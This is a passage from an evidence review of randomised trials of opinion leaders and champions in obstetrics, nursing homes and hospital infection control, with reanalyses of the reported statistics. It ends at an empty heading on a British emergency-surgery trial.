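Even so, a gain of 7 to 11 points compares well with other ways of changing what clinicians do. In other Cochrane reviews, the median gain was 4.3 points for audit and feedback (checking staff's work and reporting the results to them), 5.6 for educational visits and about 2 for printed materials.

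It is harder to say what effective opinion leaders do, because in 16 of the 24 trials the researchers did not describe how often the leaders were in contact with their colleagues. But sending doctors a written summary with a respected colleague's name on it does not seem to be enough. In Majumdar's heart-drug trial, the leaders' only contribution was a one-page summary of the evidence, faxed to the patient's doctor, and prescribing did not improve. McAlister and colleagues tried much the same for cholesterol-lowering drugs, also without effect. A later trial by Majumdar and colleagues on treating osteoporosis after a broken wrist succeeded, but nurses also taught the patients by telephone and the doctors got reminders.

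### Births after a caesarean in Ontario

In the late 1980s, Jonathan Lomas and colleagues tried to change how Ontario hospitals treated pregnant women who had already had a caesarean. A national guideline recommended offering these women a trial of labour (an attempt at vaginal birth) instead of automatically performing another caesarean. Most obstetricians in the province already knew the guideline and agreed with it, so lack of awareness was not the main obstacle.

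*Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)* describes a trial in which researchers randomly selected 16 of 51 eligible community hospitals. Eight received the guideline by post. Four carried out audit and feedback, in which each department agreed on its own criteria for repeat caesareans, audited the chart of every woman with a previous caesarean, and met every three months to discuss the gaps between its criteria and its practice. In each of the last four hospitals, the doctors had nominated a colleague as an opinion leader. The leader sent every doctor who delivered babies a binder, under the leader's own name, with the guideline, a visual aid, a reading list and letters of support, and took further action on at least two other occasions that year.

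*Adjunct clinical interventions that influence vaginal birth after cesarean rates* gives the results for each group:

| Group | Women | Had a trial of labour | Gave birth vaginally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion leader | 739 | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Guideline by post | 1,233 | 28.3% | 14.5% |
| Audit and feedback | 524 | 21.4% | 11.8% |

The audit hospitals did no better than those that only got the guideline by post. One likely reason is that each department wrote its own criteria, which were based on the guideline but did not have to match it. Lomas (1993), in *Retailing Research*, complained of compliant reviewers who judge their peers by whatever is locally accepted. An opinion leader may also reach colleagues in ways that a quarterly meeting cannot. Lomas concluded from the research of the time that more local and personal attempts to change doctors' behaviour work better.

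The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Lomas and colleagues reported p-values of 0.007 for trials of labour and 0.003 for vaginal births, but Flodgren and colleagues also faulted this trial's analysis for ignoring clustering, and they declined to reprint such p-values. The 739 women in the opinion-leader group came from only four hospitals, about 185 from each. If 5% of the variation between women were due to differences between hospitals, the group would provide about as much information as 72 unrelated women, and neither difference from the postal group would be statistically significant. The effect may well be real, since its size is typical of the other trials, but four hospitals are too few to establish it.

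The trial also does not settle whether the change was safe. Women in the opinion-leader hospitals went home sooner, and the researchers found no harm they could attribute to the intervention. But only about 280 women in those hospitals attempted labour, too few to reveal a rare complication such as a tear in the old scar.

### Oxytocin in Argentina and Uruguay

The trial with the clearest benefit for patients took place in 19 public maternity hospitals, 17 in Argentina and 2 in Uruguay. In *A Behavioral Intervention to Improve Obstetrical Care*, Althabe, Buekens and colleagues (2008) wanted staff to give more women an injection of oxytocin just after the baby is born. Oxytocin is a hormone that makes the uterus contract, which prevents heavy bleeding. They also wanted fewer routine episiotomies, cuts that widen the vaginal opening, because routine use does more harm than good.

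The researchers first held seminars at all the hospitals, so that staff everywhere started with similar knowledge. They then assigned ten hospitals at random to the intervention and nine to carry on as usual. In each of the ten, staff nominated a team of three to six doctors and midwives as opinion leaders. The package around these teams was large:

- a five-day workshop on judging research, writing guidelines and talking colleagues round, followed by one-day workshops on training others
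- training in manual skills for the staff who attended births, and one-to-one visits to discuss their views
- reminders on the walls of delivery rooms, on patient records and inside surgical packs
- monthly reports of how often each hospital used oxytocin and episiotomy
- a regional coordinator who met each team every month

This lasted 18 months. The figures below are medians across hospitals, from three months before the trial and the last three months of the intervention.

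| | Opinion-leader hospitals, before and after | Comparison hospitals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Women given oxytocin | 2.1% → 83.6% | 2.6% → 12.3% |
| Episiotomy | 41.1% → 29.9% | 43.5% → 44.5% |
| Bleeding of 500 ml or more | 18.6% → 6.9% | 9.8% → 8.1% |
| Bleeding of 1,000 ml or more | 3.0% → 0.8% | 1.5% → 0.6% |

After allowing for changes in the comparison hospitals, oxytocin use rose by 67.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38.9 to 87.1) and episiotomies fell by 10.9 points (5.8 to 16.1). Bleeding of 500 ml or more fell by 45% (9% to 71%) relative to the comparison hospitals, and bleeding of a litre or more fell by 70% (16% to 78%).

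The trial may overstate how much the opinion leaders reduced bleeding. Their hospitals started with almost twice as much heavy bleeding as the others, but by the end the rates were 6.9% and 8.1%. If some of those hospitals had simply had a bad three months before the trial, their rates would have fallen anyway. The fall also seems too large for oxytocin alone to explain. Althabe and colleagues estimated that among 1,000 births, 675 more women would get oxytocin and 100 fewer would bleed heavily. At the starting rate of 18.6%, about 126 of those 675 women would otherwise have bled heavily, so the injection would have had to prevent four in five of these cases. Doctors usually credit oxytocin with preventing about half. Some of the rest may come from having fewer cuts, or from other techniques in the guideline, such as massaging the uterus.

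A good part of the benefit seems real, for two reasons. The opinion-leader hospitals did more than catch up, as their average blood loss fell from 274 to 168 ml, well below the comparison hospitals' 215 ml. Staff also measured the blood instead of estimating it, collecting it in a plastic drape and pouring it into a calibrated jug. They had no measurement for 3.7% of women in the opinion-leader hospitals, but even if all of these women had bled heavily, the rate of heavy bleeding would have been about 11%, still far below where it started. The missing measurements leave more doubt about severe bleeding, which is much rarer. The trial was too small to show any effect on deaths, with one maternal death in each group.

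The new habits also lasted. A year after the activities stopped, staff in the opinion-leader hospitals were still giving oxytocin to 73.3% of women, compared with 7.1% in the other hospitals. In the Indian newborn unit, by contrast, skin-to-skin care declined after the champions left. One explanation is that the opinion leaders were permanent staff who stayed when the project ended. The researchers did not measure bleeding again, so any lasting benefit has to be inferred from the continued use of oxytocin.

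We cannot tell how much of this change the opinion leaders caused, because the comparison hospitals got none of the package. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, a 2025 systematic review, counts the same trial as evidence for academic detailing (training clinicians one to one) and lists the reminders and feedback as extras. During the following year, the researchers offered the comparison hospitals the whole package except the coordinators' visits. Six held a single workshop for two or three staff, none did anything else, and oxytocin use in the comparison hospitals did not rise, which suggests that the coordinators' support mattered.

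### Trials in which patients did no better

Only two other trials in the Cochrane review measured yes-or-no patient outcomes. Simunovic and colleagues tried to improve surgery for rectal cancer in 16 Canadian hospitals. The share of patients whose cancer came back in the same place differed by 0.1 percentage points between the groups, and the share left with a permanent colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, differed by 1.4 points. Sisk and colleagues recruited opinion leaders to encourage breastfeeding in 18 hospitals in New York State, and breastfeeding rates were similar in the two groups. According to their report, *Implementing evidence-based practice* (2004), the clinicians already knew a great deal about the benefits of breastfeeding and felt responsible for recommending it. Flodgren and colleagues add that the decision belongs to the mother, who may need to go back to work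 early.

They rated the certainty of the evidence from these two trials and Althabe's as very low. All three trials compared a whole package with no intervention, the results disagreed, fewer than 400 professionals took part, and breastfeeding is only an indirect measure of the baby's health.

Five more trials measured patients' results on a scale, such as pain or blood sugar, and four of them found no clear benefit. Patients with cancer pain, whiplash or diabetes did about as well with or without opinion leaders, and patients awaiting surgery fasted for about as long. The exception was an American trial on childhood asthma by Cabana and colleagues, in which parents reported an average of 0.25 fewer emergency visits per child per year. Hospital admissions did not change, and only 8% of the invited doctors had agreed to take part.

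Of these trials, the diabetes trial by O'Connor and colleagues came closest to measuring what an opinion leader adds for patients. It compared doctors who worked through simulated cases with doctors who did the same and also had an opinion leader. Patients of the second group ended with slightly worse long-term blood sugar, higher by 0.19 units. The reviewers read this as little or no difference, with low certainty.

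### Why the maternity trial succeeded

Althabe's trial differed from the others mainly in what the opinion leaders were promoting. Althabe, Buekens and colleagues explain in their protocol, *A cluster randomized controlled trial of a behavioral intervention* (2005), published before the results, that they chose two practices where research had already settled what staff should do and hospitals were doing the opposite. Oxytocin, for instance, was already known to work. In the formula linking adherence to harm, the harm prevented per case was known to be substantial, so the leaders only had to raise adherence.

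Oxytocin use also had plenty of room to rise. The researchers excluded five hospitals that already gave it to more than a quarter of women, and in the typical remaining hospital almost no women received it. Wright and colleagues tested local opinion leaders in a Canadian trial about examining enough lymph nodes after colon cancer surgery, but an outside expert lectured at all the hospitals just before the leaders began. Practice improved so much in both groups that the leaders may have had little left to add.

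Finally, heavy bleeding after birth was common and began within hours of a midwife giving or forgetting the injection. At the start it happened to nearly one woman in five, so a few thousand births were enough to see a change. By contrast, a rectal tumour can take years to return, and whether it does depends on the stage of the disease, other treatment and the surgeon's skill, and skill is much harder to change than whether someone gives an injection.

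One successful trial that differed from the others in so many ways cannot show which of these features mattered. But the first is the most likely to be essential, because persuading people to adopt a practice that doesn't work cannot produce a benefit. Lomas's plan for spreading research through respected colleagues assumes that the research is valid, and he accepts that doctors may sometimes ignore a guideline because they think it will not help their patients. He also observes that drug manufacturers understand the competing influences on doctors better than anyone. Colleagues' trust is just as useful for selling a poor product as for spreading a good practice. An opinion leader who promoted an AI tool of unknown benefit could be as persuasive as the midwives in Argentina, and patients might gain nothing.

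Even a proven treatment does not suit everyone. Soumerai, McLaughlin, Gurwitz and colleagues (1998) combined opinion leaders with performance feedback in hospitals treating heart attacks. Use of aspirin and beta-blockers, which are cheap and fairly safe, rose faster. Use of clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause dangerous bleeding, stayed at about 73% of eligible elderly patients. Nearly two-thirds of those who went without were over 85, had another serious illness or had taken at least six hours to arrive. Many of those decisions may have been right, but a target based only on uptake would have counted them as failures.

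The same leaders, with the same training, raised the use of a new drug by 67 percentage points but reduced episiotomy, an established practice, by only 11. At the end of the trial, staff were still performing episiotomies in two-thirds of births to first-time mothers. Althabe and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to adopt a new practice than to abandon a common one. If so, respected colleagues may be less effective at getting people to stop doing something.

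### When adherence got worse

In two of the Cochrane review's comparisons, the lower quartile was slightly below zero, so in some trials adherence improved less with opinion leaders than without them. With so few trials, chance alone could produce that. Flodgren and colleagues looked in the reports for other reasons and emphasise two.

Leaders with many goals may push some at the expense of others. Stross and colleagues measured 14 aspects of care for rheumatoid arthritis in 114 patients. The reviewers think the leaders may have put their effort into the aspects that mattered most to them, though nobody recorded how the leaders spent their time. A Canadian trial on children's pain shows how this can happen. Johnston and colleagues trained nurses to coach their colleagues first in assessing pain and then, once a nurse was recording it for 75–80% of patients, in treating it. Only one of the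 three hospitals reached that level overall, so most of the coaching probably went into recording pain and little into relieving it. A champion told to promote both the use of a tool and caution in using it could likewise put most of their effort into promoting use, especially if managers measure only that.

The other possible explanation is that the groups differed from the start. Hodnett and colleagues asked nurse opinion leaders in ten Canadian hospitals to get their colleagues to give women more support during labour, hoping that fewer would need an epidural. The researchers had not measured how common epidurals were beforehand, and the hospitals differed in other ways, so an apparent setback could reflect a difference that existed before the trial. The trial also shows how awkward "adherence" can be as a measure, because many women want an epidural and every woman who chose one counted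 against the nurses.

### Newer trials

When Flodgren and colleagues searched in July 2018, six relevant trials were still listed as unfinished. One compares midwives with doctors as opinion leaders for a guideline on newborn care. It would be a fairer test of whether a persuader needs authority than the American survey of nurse and physician champions for heart attack care.

More recently, researchers working on caesareans have made the opinion leader one part of a larger package. *Process evaluation for OptiBIRTH, a randomised controlled trial of a complex intervention* describes a European project to increase vaginal births after a caesarean. The project used a midwife and an obstetrician as opinion leaders at each site, along with classes for women, an information session for clinicians and a website. The project team chose the leaders by interview instead of asking colleagues to nominate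 them, so they were closer to appointed champions than to Lomas's opinion leaders. *Implementation and evaluation of nonclinical interventions for appropriate use of cesarean section* describes QUALI-DEC, a project for hospitals in low- and middle-income countries that combines opinion leaders with audit, a decision aid for women and a companion during labour. Such packages may well help more women than a lone opinion leader, but researchers cannot tell from them how much of the help came from the opinion leader.

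## Champions in nursing homes

Randomised trials of champions are rare in most of health care, but Hall and colleagues found 12 in nursing homes, 11 of them cluster-randomised, in a search up to July 2020. The champions promoted mouth care, dementia care, infection control, nutrition, palliative care, or ways of spotting and preventing depression, delirium and pressure ulcers. They were nursing staff, from registered nurses to care assistants, with extra training in one subject and some responsibility for it. In ten trials the champion did much of the project's work, such as teaching colleagues or bringing in a screening tool. None of the research teams explained how the homes chose their champions, and only two reported how long the training lasted (2.5 to 15 hours).

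All 12 trials tested the champion as part of a package, usually with staff training and often with reminders or feedback. Hall and colleagues judged all of them to be at high risk of bias. Seven were missing too much outcome data, and four of the 11 cluster-randomised trials did not account for clustering in their analysis.

Only three trials provided figures on whether staff followed the guideline. Eleven measured residents' health, but nine of those lacked figures on whether staff followed the guideline, so a disappointing result in them has no clear explanation. Staff may have ignored the champion, or they may have followed the guideline fully without any benefit to residents.

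### The same training with and without a champion

*A randomized control trial to evaluate the beyondblue depression training program* (McCabe, Karantzas and colleagues, 2013) came close to isolating the effect of a champion. It compared staff in Australian aged-care homes who were trained to recognise depression, staff who had the same training plus a champion, and staff who had neither. By Hall's calculation, the champion raised correct detection of depression by 23 percentage points over training alone (95% confidence interval 5 to 52). Training and a champion together raised it by 44 points over no training (17 to 71), so about half of that gain seems to have come from the champion.

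That would be a large effect, but the comparison involved only 69 staff, and the published interval around 23 looks wrong. The interval around 44 extends 27 points in each direction, as expected, but the one around 23 extends 18 points down and 29 up. If its lower limit were −5, it would extend 28 down and 29 up, so the review may have lost a minus sign. This is only a suspicion, because some of the review's other intervals are also a little lopsided. If the limit is −5, the result would be consistent with the champion having added nothing. Hall and colleagues rate the certainty as very low in their summary table but low in their text.

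Staff who look harder for depression may also suspect it in residents who do not have it. Suppose that 30 of a home's 100 residents are depressed. A gain of 23 percentage points in detection means finding about 7 more of them. If staff also become 10 percentage points more likely to suspect depression in the other 70, they wrongly flag 7 more people, and doctors have to work out which of the flagged residents are depressed.

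Even a correct referral may not change a resident's treatment much. The same research group's *Staff-focused interventions to increase referrals for depression in aged care facilities* (Davison, Karantzas and colleagues, 2013) covered 216 residents of seven homes. Training alone did not lead staff to refer more residents to a doctor. Training plus a routine screening protocol did, but the treatment that residents received barely changed.

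### Pressure ulcers in Belgium

Pressure ulcers are wounds that form where a person sits or lies on the same spot for too long. Staff prevent them with suitable cushions and mattresses and by repositioning residents. *A multi-faceted tailored strategy to implement an electronic clinical decision support system* (Beeckman, Clays and colleagues, 2013) reports a 16-week trial of software to help staff choose the right prevention for each resident. The trial covered 464 residents on 11 wards in four Belgian nursing homes. Six wards had the software along with interactive teaching, reminders, monitoring, feedback and a key nurse who acted as champion. The other five received a paper copy of the prevention protocol and a half-hour lecture.

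According to Hall and colleagues, the share of residents who received proper ulcer prevention while sitting in a chair was 44.8 points higher in the champion wards (32 to 61). In bed the difference was only 4.1 points (−3 to 9). In the champion wards, staff attitude scores also rose from about 74% to 83.5%, while the comparison wards stayed near 72%. Knowledge of prevention among champion-ward staff did not improve significantly and remained poor.

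The results for the ulcers themselves are harder to interpret. Beeckman and colleagues found no significant improvement in how many residents had one, and called their strategy only partially successful. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Pressure Ulcer Management*, a systematic review, describes the fall as clinically meaningful but not statistically significant. Hall and colleagues report a difference of 0 points (−3 to 2) in their table. Their text reports a slight improvement across all four categories of ulcer, but no significant difference for category two and above. The table and text are consistent if the table leaves out the mildest category, in which the skin is red but unbroken.

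Small numbers are part of the problem. With 464 residents, an interval as narrow as −3 to 2 points implies that only about 2% had one of these ulcers. A trial would need about 2,300 residents per group, before allowing for clustering, to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate. The care could also have been too inconsistent to help, since a resident who sits on a good cushion by day but lies unprotected at night is still at risk.

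### Helping residents do more for themselves

Hall and colleagues write that adherence and residents' health both improved in the two trials that measured both. For the Belgian trial, this holds only if reddened skin is counted. The claim is sounder for the other trial, which Resnick, Galik and colleagues (2011) describe in *Testing the effect of function-focused care in assisted living*. In function-focused care, staff encourage residents to wash, dress and walk for themselves as far as they can, instead of doing these things for them.

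Staff provided this care 21 percentage points more often where there was a champion (12 to 30). Residents at those sites scored 4.77 points higher on the Barthel Index, a measure of everyday abilities such as dressing and walking (1.39 to 8.15). But the trial had only 169 residents in four assisted-living sites, the assessors knew which sites had the programme, and too many residents dropped out. Encouraging frail people to move more could lead to falls. With the programme, injuries were 7 percentage points more common (−5 to 20) and emergency visits after a fall were 4 percentage points more common (−2 to 10), but both differences could be due to chance.

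*Testing the Implementation of Function-focused Care in Assisted Living Settings* (2021) reports a much larger trial of the approach, which eased this worry. The trial covered 85 sites and 794 residents with an average age of 89. For a year, a research nurse worked with a champion and a small team at each site in the programme. Residents at these sites declined less than those at the other sites, and staff gave more function-focused care.

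A companion article, *The Impact of a Randomized Controlled Trial Testing the Implementation of Function-Focused Care* (2021), reports the safety outcomes. The share of residents who had a fall went from 26% to 20% at the programme sites and from 24% to 25% at the others, a significant difference. This is one of the few cases where a package with a champion improved both staff behaviour and a safety outcome. But by 12 months, 7% of residents at the programme sites had moved to a nursing home, compared with 2% at the others, also a significant difference. Staff at the programme sites may have watched residents more closely and noticed sooner when someone needed more care, or the programme may have been too demanding for some residents. Emergency and hospital transfers did not differ between the two groups, which makes serious harm less likely.

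### Why most health outcomes did not change

The table gives Hall's figures for homes that had a champion package compared with homes that had no such package.

| Outcome | Difference with the champion package (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plaque on teeth | 0.28 lower (0.55 lower to no difference) | Moderate |
| Plaque on dentures | 0.34 lower (0.50 to 0.18 lower) | Moderate |
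| Agitation | 0.49 higher (2.39 lower to 3.37 higher) | Low |
| Infections | Hazard ratio 0.99 (0.87 to 1.12) | Very low |
| Delirium | 3 points lower (10 lower to 4 higher) | Very low |
| Moderate or severe malnutrition | Odds ratio 1.6 (0.8 to 3.1) | Very low |
| Quality of life | 0.03 higher (0.01 lower to 0.07 higher) | Very low |

Reduced plaque is the best-supported gain. The dental index runs from 0 to 3, so a fall of 0.28 is small but probably real. Like the bleeding that oxytocin prevents, plaque responds quickly to one simple action, and a trial of a few hundred people can detect the change. Everyday abilities respond similarly, because residents who practise dressing get better at it. The fall in plaque does not by itself show that residents had less pain or illness.

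Infections and delirium have many causes, so staff can follow a guideline well and still see little change. The infection trial, which Chami and colleagues ran in French nursing homes, is the most informative of these null results. Its champions promoted hygiene with teaching, reminders and better access to hand sanitiser. The interval excludes a reduction of more than 13%, so any benefit was small. Nobody measured whether staff cleaned their hands more often, so the champions could have failed to influence staff, or the programme itself could have been ineffective. The researchers also counted infections partly from case notes, and if the programme prompted staff to record infections more carefully, this could have hidden a small benefit.

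The other null results are weaker evidence because their intervals are wide enough to include real benefit or harm. The malnutrition estimate, for example, is compatible with odds a fifth lower or three times as high.

In a small British trial of delirium prevention by Siddiqi and colleagues, hospital admissions were 22 points lower in homes with champions (37 to 7 lower). Delirium was only 3 points lower, so preventing it can hardly account for the difference in admissions. With so few homes, chance differences between them are a likely explanation.

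The favourable and null results are therefore compatible. Staff behaviour improved at least partly wherever researchers measured it, and residents clearly benefited when the new behaviour directly affected the measured outcome. In the Belgian trial, care improved more than ulcers did. Similarly, use rose without better outcomes in three of the studies that Santos and colleagues reviewed.

### Dementia care

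The largest trial of a champion programme for people with dementia is not among Hall's 12. In *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life*, Ballard, Corbett and colleagues (2018) tested the WHELD programme in 69 British nursing homes with 847 residents. Each programme home had two champions, who trained for one day a month over four months. They learned to plan care around each resident's interests, organise enjoyable activities, understand distress and question the use of antipsychotic drugs. They then taught their colleagues, with up to eight hours a month of help from a visiting therapist. The other homes carried on as usual.

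After nine months, quality of life was 2.5 points better in the champion homes on a scale from 31 to 124 (0.8 to 4.3). Agitation was 4.3 points better on a scale from 29 to 203 (1.2 to 7.4). Both effects are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also depend on interviews with care staff who knew whether their home had the programme, although the researchers did not interview the champions themselves. The proportion of positive interactions between staff and residents also rose more in the champion homes.

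One of the programme's aims was to make care safer by reducing the use of antipsychotics, which increase the risk of stroke and death in people with dementia, but use did not fall (relative risk 1.06, 0.62 to 1.82). At the start, 78 of 443 residents in the usual-care homes (18%) and 75 of 404 in the champion homes (19%) took these drugs. Ballard and colleagues put the figure below 10% and suggest that there was little to reduce, but their table divides the number of users in each group by the total for both groups. A more convincing explanation, which they also give, is that doctors prescribe these drugs, the champions could only prompt a review, and the doctors received little more than educational material. Use fell in an earlier, smaller trial that did more to educate the doctors.

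Serious adverse events were more frequent in the champion homes, at 72 per 100 residents compared with 58 in the other homes. The article describes the events as balanced, with totals of 291 and 258, but the champion homes had fewer residents. They also had more serious falls (30 compared with 14) and more deaths (122 compared with 103). The deaths amount to 30% of the randomised residents in the champion homes and 23% in the others, a ratio of 1.3. The article gives a relative risk of 1.08 (0.86 to 1.35) and does not explain why this differs from 1.3.

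Chance could account for the difference. The interval around 1.3 runs from about 0.98 to 1.7 after a rough adjustment for the similarity between residents of the same home. Champion homes may also have reported falls more fully, though that would not explain the deaths. They started with a smaller share of residents with severe dementia, 19% against 23% in the other homes. These results do not show that the programme was dangerous, but they provide no evidence that residents were safer.

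The programme cost £8,627 per home, just over half of it for the champions' own time. Ballard and colleagues report an overall saving of £4,740 per resident, but £4,399 of it came from accommodation charges, which were already lower in the champion homes before the programme began.

Other dementia trials that gave staff a similar role have been less successful. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of the Managing Agitation and Raising Quality of Life* (Livingston, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of staff training in 20 English care homes, in which champions had a minor role. *The value of supportive care*, a review of dementia programmes, reports no benefit from the training for agitation, antipsychotic use or quality-adjusted life years. Livingston and colleagues concluded that homes might need a more intensive programme, run by professional staff over a longer period.

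*Effectiveness of Dementia Care Mapping to reduce agitation in care home residents* reports on 50 homes, 31 of which trained two members of staff to observe residents systematically and help colleagues act on what they saw. Sixteen months later, agitation was 2.1 points lower in these homes than in those giving usual care, but the range of uncertainty (4.7 lower to 0.4 higher) included no difference. The programme was no better than usual care on any outcome.

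Hall's pooled estimate, WHELD and the mapping trial all used the same agitation scale. A rough average of the three, allowing for the disagreement between them, is a reduction of about 2 points, with a margin of error from a 4.5-point reduction to a slight increase. WHELD did best, and its champions had more training and outside support than Livingston's minor champions. That is a plausible reason for the difference, and it fits the Argentine trial, where oxytocin use stayed low in hospitals that had workshops but no visiting coordinator. But the programmes also differed in content.

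A later version of WHELD was delivered online to 149 British homes during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Impact of the iWHELD digital person‐centered care program on quality of life* reports better quality of life after 16 weeks, less use of psychotropic drugs and no worsening of agitation. The fall in drug use is the kind of result researchers had hoped for in the earlier trial, and shows that a programme aimed at care staff can influence prescribing. Like the earlier trial, this trial compared the whole programme with usual care.

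Researchers have more recently studied what makes some champions more effective than others. In *Ensuring Success*, Carpenter, Magid and colleagues (2025) interviewed champions over five years in an American project that helped seriously ill veterans, some of them in nursing homes, discuss the goals of their care. They started from the premise that having a champion does not ensure that a project succeeds.

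*Can clinician champions reduce potentially inappropriate medications in people living with dementia?* (Parchman, Perloff and Ritter, 2022) describes the design of a two-year trial in two American networks of health care providers. The champions are clinicians who try to persuade colleagues to stop prescribing risky drugs. The design addresses safety more directly because the researchers planned to count emergency visits and hospital admissions caused by falls, as well as prescriptions.

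## Champions in hospital safety programmes

Champions should be most likely to make patients safer in hospital programmes where their whole task is to prevent harm, for example by cutting infections or helping patients survive dangerous surgery. In a survey of Israeli intensive care units, infections were about half as common in units with champions. But survival did not improve in a randomised trial of nearly 16,000 British patients in which local clinicians led the programme.

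### Bloodstream infections in Israel

Patients in intensive care often have a central line, a tube that delivers drugs and fluids into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In June 2017, Israel's national infection-control centre asked hospitals which of 14 precautions beyond the standard ones their general intensive care units used. These included equipment, such as ultrasound to guide the needle, and ways of working, such as audits, simulator training and ward champions. *The association between implementation of second-tier prevention practices and CLABSI incidence* (Ben-David, Vaturi and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers from 24 units with their infection rates in the first half of 2017.

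Units with ward champions had 0.47 times as many infections per day of central-line use as units without them (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). The ratios were lower for simulator training (0.38) and for audits of how staff inserted the lines (0.35). But the researchers analysed each precaution separately, and units with champions probably took other precautions too. Each additional precaution was associated with 19% fewer infections on average, so three or four others could account for the difference even if the champions had no effect (0.81 to the power of 3.6 is 0.47).

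The survey also covers few infections. Israel's 29 general intensive care units recorded 210 of them in all of 2017, so six months of data would include only about 100. Rates ranged from zero to 17 per 1,000 line-days, and a few units with an unusually bad six months could have changed the ratio for champions considerably.

*Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection* (Ben-David, Vaturi and colleagues, 2023) followed all 29 units from 2011 to 2019. Infections fell from 7.4 per 1,000 line-days at the start to 3.8 in the years after the national centre introduced guidelines and began telling each hospital its own rate. Progress then stalled, so the authorities added a target, site visits, more frequent feedback, simulator training and payments to hospitals that met national standards, and published each hospital's rate. Infections averaged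 2.1 per 1,000 line-days in 2018 and 2019.

Twenty-one hospitals answered the survey of precautions in both 2017 and 2018. The fourteen that had taken few precautions at first increased their average from 6.0 to 9.9, and their infection rate fell from 4.4 to 1.9, a ratio of 0.44. The other seven stayed at about 10 precautions, and their rate did not change significantly. If each precaution prevents 19% of infections, as the first survey suggested, then 3.9 more precautions should give the observed ratio of 0.44.

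This match makes it more likely that the precautions prevent infections, but it does not show what the champions contributed. The largest increases were in simulator training and in disinfecting caps for the lines. The programme had no control group, and units with high rates had more room to improve. Bloodstream infections unrelated to central lines also fell by 8.8% a year, regardless of the programme's phase. Once money and reputation depended on the figures, doctors may also have taken fewer blood samples. The national centre checked every positive sample but did not record how many samples each unit took.

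### A champion for using something less

Most champions encourage colleagues to use something more, but a physician at the Montreal Children's Hospital encouraged hers to use urinary catheters less, because the risk of infection grows with every day that a catheter stays in. *Presence of a Physician Safety Champion Is Associated with a Reduction* (Zavalkoff, Korah and Quach, 2015) describes her work in the hospital's 12-bed intensive care unit. The unit's catheter use and catheter infection rate were both above the 90th percentile for comparable units in an American surveillance network. Teaching by the infection-control team and an informal agreement to review catheters on ward rounds had changed little.

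The hospital hired the champion in April 2010 as a clinician and quality improvement officer, without extra pay for the second role. She raised the problem at monthly meetings and displayed charts of catheter use in the unit. She also led the writing of a policy under which the team on duty asked every day whether each child still needed a catheter. Every three months she asked staff what made the policy hard to follow. For 12 weeks a year she also treated patients on the unit and argued for removing catheters when it was medically appropriate.

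The researchers compared the times when she was at work with the year before she arrived and with her two maternity leaves. The leaves are a useful comparison because their timing had nothing to do with how the unit used catheters. Children had a catheter on 39% of days when she was at work and 44% of days when she was not (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.90). Central lines, which she had not targeted, were used more when she was at work, so less severe illness among the children is unlikely to explain the lower catheter use.

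The yearly figures are much less favourable. They give the share of patient-days on which a child had a urinary catheter.

| Year, from 1 April | Champion present | Champion absent |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | – | 44% |
| 2010–11 | 52% | 50% |
| 2011–12 | 33% | – |
| 2012–13 | 38% | 38% |
| 2013–14 (first three months) | 34% | – |

In the two years that included periods with and without the champion, catheter use was about the same in both (odds ratio about 1.03). The overall difference comes from comparing different years, mainly from the low figure for 2011–12, when she was present throughout. The published analysis adjusted for year, but perhaps only for a steady trend, which would not capture a sudden drop. The counts for 2010–11 also disagree with a total elsewhere in the article, so they may contain an error.

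Zavalkoff and colleagues think that the reduction did not last while the champion was away. But catheter use was 38% both during her second leave and in the rest of that year. The daily review may have become a habit that no longer depended on her, which would be a better result than the one they claim. Or something else may have changed in 2011, and one unit's records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

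The unchanged infection rate is weaker evidence against the champion than it seems, because the researchers counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days. If staff use fewer catheters but each one is as risky as before, that rate stays the same while fewer children are infected. A drop in catheter use from 44% to 39% in this unit means about 180 fewer catheter-days a year. At the unit's average of about 10 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, that would prevent roughly two infections a year. The unit recorded only 52 infections in more than four years, so a benefit of that size would be very hard to detect.

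The champion had two advantages. Staff already suspected they were overusing urinary catheters, whereas they believed they used central lines only when necessary. The policy also replaced a vague aim with a daily question about each patient. PSNet's *Prompting rounding teams to address a daily best practice checklist* (2019) summarises a study of another children's intensive care unit, where a quality champion prompted the team to discuss a safety checklist every day. Urinary catheter days and length of stay fell, but this study also covered only one unit.

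Zavalkoff and colleagues also cite a project in outpatient cancer care in which a clinician champion encouraged staff to report adverse events. A champion who succeeds at this will raise the number of recorded incidents, at least at first, even if patients are no worse off.

### How far a champion's influence reaches

The flu vaccination study by Slaunwhite and colleagues shows how a champion can influence close colleagues. Santos and colleagues report that vaccination in the units with champions rose from 44% of staff the year before to 54%, while the rate in the other units hardly changed and was 11 points lower than in the units with champions.

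Vaccinating staff is a safety measure because staff can infect patients, but its effect on patients is indirect. Suppose that 10% of unvaccinated staff would catch flu in a winter and that the vaccine prevents half of those cases. Vaccinating ten more of every 100 staff would then prevent one case per 200 staff, and only some of those cases would have spread to a patient. The benefit to patients was probably too small for one hospital to measure.

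Champions seem to find it harder to influence another profession than their own. Campbell's study covered 120 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and was part of Keystone, a joint project of Michigan intensive care units. Nurse champions improved nurses' screening (p < 0.001), but physicians were not significantly more likely to start treatment (p = 0.45).

Zavalkoff and colleagues cite Campbell's study as a case where champions failed to improve patient outcomes, but its second measure was what the physicians did, and it did not measure patients' health. The result for physicians is also uncertain. Only some of the 120 patients had severe sepsis, and they were divided between the periods before and after, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

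Other studies show a similar pattern. Champions in British nursing homes could ask doctors to review antipsychotic drugs but did not reduce the use of those drugs. In the American heart-attack survey, hospitals with only a nurse champion had the highest death rate. Where a champion has no partner in the other profession, an agreed procedure that requires that profession to respond to the champion might help.

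### EPOCH: a national trial in emergency surgery

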